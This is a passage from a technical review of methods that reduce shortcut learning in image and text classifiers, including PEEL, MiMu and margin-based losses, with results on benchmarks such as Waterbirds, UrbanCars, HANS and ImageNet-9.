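| Accuracy gained on cartons with a watermark | 30 | 18 | 36 | 10 |
| Accuracy lost with new textures | 69.4 | 66.8 | 66.5 | about 61 |
| Accuracy lost on artistic versions | 56.2 | 52.6 | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| Accuracy lost with new backgrounds | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

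The full method did better than ERM on every shortcut measure, although a single last layer did better on artistic versions. Equal averaging reduced the watermark's effect much less, so much of the benefit depends on recognising the alteration. Recognition may fail when a shortcut appears in a form that the classifier has not seen. The loss from new textures remained very large, and the method corrects only the shortcuts on the researcher's list.

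### Edits proposed and checked automatically

Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), tests which edits matter to a particular network. It works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Apply each candidate type of edit to held-out images. A validator, usually another model, rejects edits that seem to have changed the core feature.
3. Measure how much each type changes the network's score. Keep those that change it significantly more than harmless edits do, such as mirroring the image.
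4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if more than 15% of its accepted edits could be faulty.
5. Retrain the network on edited images, then return to step 2. Stop when no new type passes.

Step 3 uses scores because a shortcut may not change the model's answer when other shortcuts outweigh it. In the experiment with eight artificial marks, a version of PEEL that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. The version that used scores found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 71.2%.

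The audit guards against false accepts, which are edits that change the core feature but get past the validator. Suppose an editing program is meant to replace the background behind a gull but also turns the gull into a sparrow. If the picture keeps the label "waterbird", training on it makes the network rely less on the bird, so the remaining shortcuts have more influence relative to the bird.

For a linear model trained on noisy cues, Alavi calculates the share of false accepts that training can tolerate before some flip group fails:

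$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

Here $p$ is the core's predictivity and $R$ is the total salience of the shortcuts that the edits do not cover. If the bird is right 92% of the time and a watermark with 90% predictivity is the only uncovered shortcut, the limit is

$$\delta^* = \frac{0.92 - 0.90}{0.84} \approx 2.4\%$$

If the edits also cover the watermark, the limit rises to 50%. An audit of 50 edits may be too small to enforce the lower limit. Even if none of them are faulty, the audit only rules out fault rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out 2.4% would take about 125 edits without a fault.

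When the original training data contain no exceptions to the uncovered shortcuts, a single false accept can make the max-margin solution ignore the core feature completely. A classifier that uses only those shortcuts gets every training image right, including the false accept, whereas the core feature gets it wrong. In one simulation with 1,000 training points, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

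Deep networks are less fragile, but false accepts can still lower their accuracy considerably. Alavi trained a network on bird photographs with random backgrounds, which left the watermark as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% with clean edits to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class. The theory had predicted a tolerance of 10%. After this result, Alavi revised the prediction to 3% to account for only 21% of the birds being waterbirds.

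Alavi tested PEEL with a prepared list of edits and with edits the system proposed itself. In the second version, a vision-language model describes images that are difficult for the network and images that it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into a list of possible cues, such as "forest backgrounds", and the system tests each cue by adding or removing it. The edits are either exact or generated. Exact edits use the separate image layers from which the benchmark was built. For generated edits, an image model repaints part of the finished picture.

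The table compares worst-group accuracy for networks that Alavi trained under the same protocol. It includes ShortcutProbe, a method that looks for shortcuts using held-out images with class labels but no shortcut labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with a watermark | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 89.6% | 86.9% |
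| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | – | 88.5% |
| PEEL, prepared exact edits | 94.0% | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| PEEL, proposed exact edits | 93.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| PEEL, proposed generated edits | 80.0% | 78.9% | 72.0% |

With exact edits, PEEL did better than the methods that use shortcut labels. But the layers of every image provide more information than a shortcut label, and few real datasets include them. The benchmark's construction also determined the few exact edits the system could choose from. Its proposals on UrbanCars also benefited from a validation set in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the class label, so most of the difficult images were ones where a shortcut misled the model.

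Generated edits are the more realistic test. The UrbanCars result of 72.0% averages three complete runs, which scored 64.8%, 74.4% and 76.8%. The image model rarely damaged the object, but it often failed to change the shortcut. Across the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the type of background. None of the image models tested could reliably add or remove a watermark. On CelebA, the complete runs averaged 42.8%, slightly below ERM's 44.8%. Generated edits did help on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures for which no exact edits exist, raising worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% in one test and from 34.1% to 46.5% in another.

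Alavi also tried a network that learns its own edits, with the image model CLIP as the validator. The network mostly painted over the object. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that destroyed the animal in the cat and dog pictures and 92% of those that destroyed the bird, and training on the results brought no reliable improvement. A validator can therefore fail badly when the editing network learns to exploit its mistakes.

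For text, choosing among the edits did not help. A language model rewrote MNLI sentence pairs according to 12 instructions, such as adding a negation or lengthening the hypothesis. Alavi then tested BERT on HANS, which tests for the overlap shortcut.

| Training | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% |
| All 12 kinds of rewrite | 64.7% |
| Kinds selected by PEEL | 62.4% |
| Kinds based on hypotheses from BERT's mistakes | 62.8% |
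| Method that is given the overlap shortcut | 69.8% |

With another training objective, using all the rewrites gave 63.3%, about the same as selecting among them. The likely reason is that weakening the overlap cue required pairs with complete overlap but no entailment, and at most 2.1% of the language model's accepted rewrites were of this kind. The system also never proposed overlap as a possible shortcut. It counted words in single sentences and used a language model to compare examples, and neither step detected the relation between premise and hypothesis.

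Some of the improvement may have come from longer training. Using all the rewrites gave 59.4% after 4,000 steps and 64.7% after 12,000. Tu and colleagues also found that BERT's accuracy on HANS rises with further fine-tuning even without rewrites.

### No information about the shortcuts

Zhao and colleagues designed MiMu for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models and many image models. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each word or image patch contributes to its calculations. MiMu is based on the assumption that a network relying on shortcuts tends to be overconfident and to concentrate its attention on a few words or patches.

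The method trains two networks with the same architecture. The first, called the source model, adds a squared error to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_c\sum_k(\hat{y}_k-y_k)^2 - \sum_k y_k\log\hat{y}_k$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The aim is to make the source model's confidence match its accuracy. The researchers then freeze this model and train a second one, the target model, which learns from the correct labels and from the source model's probabilities.

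During this training, MiMu hides a random 10% to 20% of the positions in the attention weights, so the target model cannot always depend on the same ones. It also penalises the largest half of the differences between the two models' attention at the remaining positions. Without this alignment, the target model might find a strong shortcut elsewhere. A final adjustment calibrates the target model's probabilities.

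The table compares MiMu with ERM. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share many words, and some of the pairs are paraphrases. The image networks trained on pictures in which a watermark identified the class.

| Test | ERM | MiMu |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched test set | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| MNLI, mismatched test set | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| HANS | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 85.2% | 69.8% |
| PAWS, other pairs | 23.2% | 54.6% |
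| ImageNet-9, ordinary pictures | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random watermarks | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-9, both random | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-200, ordinary pictures | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet-200, random backgrounds | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-200, artistic versions | 38.8% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet-200, artistic versions with random watermarks | 38.2% | 42.1% |

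MiMu improved almost every out-of-distribution result with little loss of in-distribution accuracy. The exception was PAWS, where it recognised far more of the non-paraphrases but misclassified more of the real paraphrases. Part of the change is therefore a general shift towards answering "not a paraphrase", although the average of the two accuracies rose from 54.2% to 62.2%.

On ImageNet-9, the source model alone produced most of the improvement, scoring 79.5% with random backgrounds and 80.7% with random watermarks. This is somewhat surprising, because the added squared error does not change the ideal solution. Both parts of the loss are lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and with noisy cues the true probabilities depend on the shortcuts. The benefit must therefore come from how the network learns from limited data.

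Random masking may work less well for shortcuts that are spread over the whole input. If compression traces cover an entire picture, hiding a tenth of it leaves most of them visible. Zhao and colleagues note a related problem, that a single word or patch may contain several shortcuts. They found that hiding 20% of positions worked best for text and 10% for images, but they judged this partly by out-of-distribution tests, which a user with no information about the shortcuts would not have.

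Another approach is to stop the network from becoming much more confident on ordinary examples than on exceptions. Puli and colleagues developed several losses to do this, called margin-control losses, based on their theory of uniform margins. The losses don't require a separate stage for finding the shortcuts, and they reportedly led to less shortcut learning than ERM on image and text benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. But the standard groups in those two image datasets cover only one shortcut each, so the results don't show how well the losses work when several shortcuts are misleading at once.

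Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, works in a similar way, and other researchers have tested it with several shortcuts. For two classes, the loss of an example with margin $m$ is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.63 and rises beyond that, so a network cannot keep reducing it by using a shortcut to become more confident on ordinary examples.

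On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 3.6 points and the joint gap from 69.2 to 36.1, with in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged at 97.3%. But the background gap barely changed, at 15.0 points compared with 15.3 under ERM. They also used shortcut labels in the validation set to decide when to stop training, so the experiment still relied on some shortcut information. On ImageNet, where they trained only the last layer, the penalty had almost no effect. Adding a watermark lowered accuracy by 26.0 points, compared with 25.4 under ERM.

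The penalty also made almost no difference in Zhao and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-9 with watermarks. The penalty may have been too small, or the cause may have been the training data, in which the watermark always identified the class. A network that used only the watermark could give every training picture the same margin, so a loss that favours equal margins would not push it towards using the object. Adding some training pictures with the wrong watermark would help to distinguish between these explanations.
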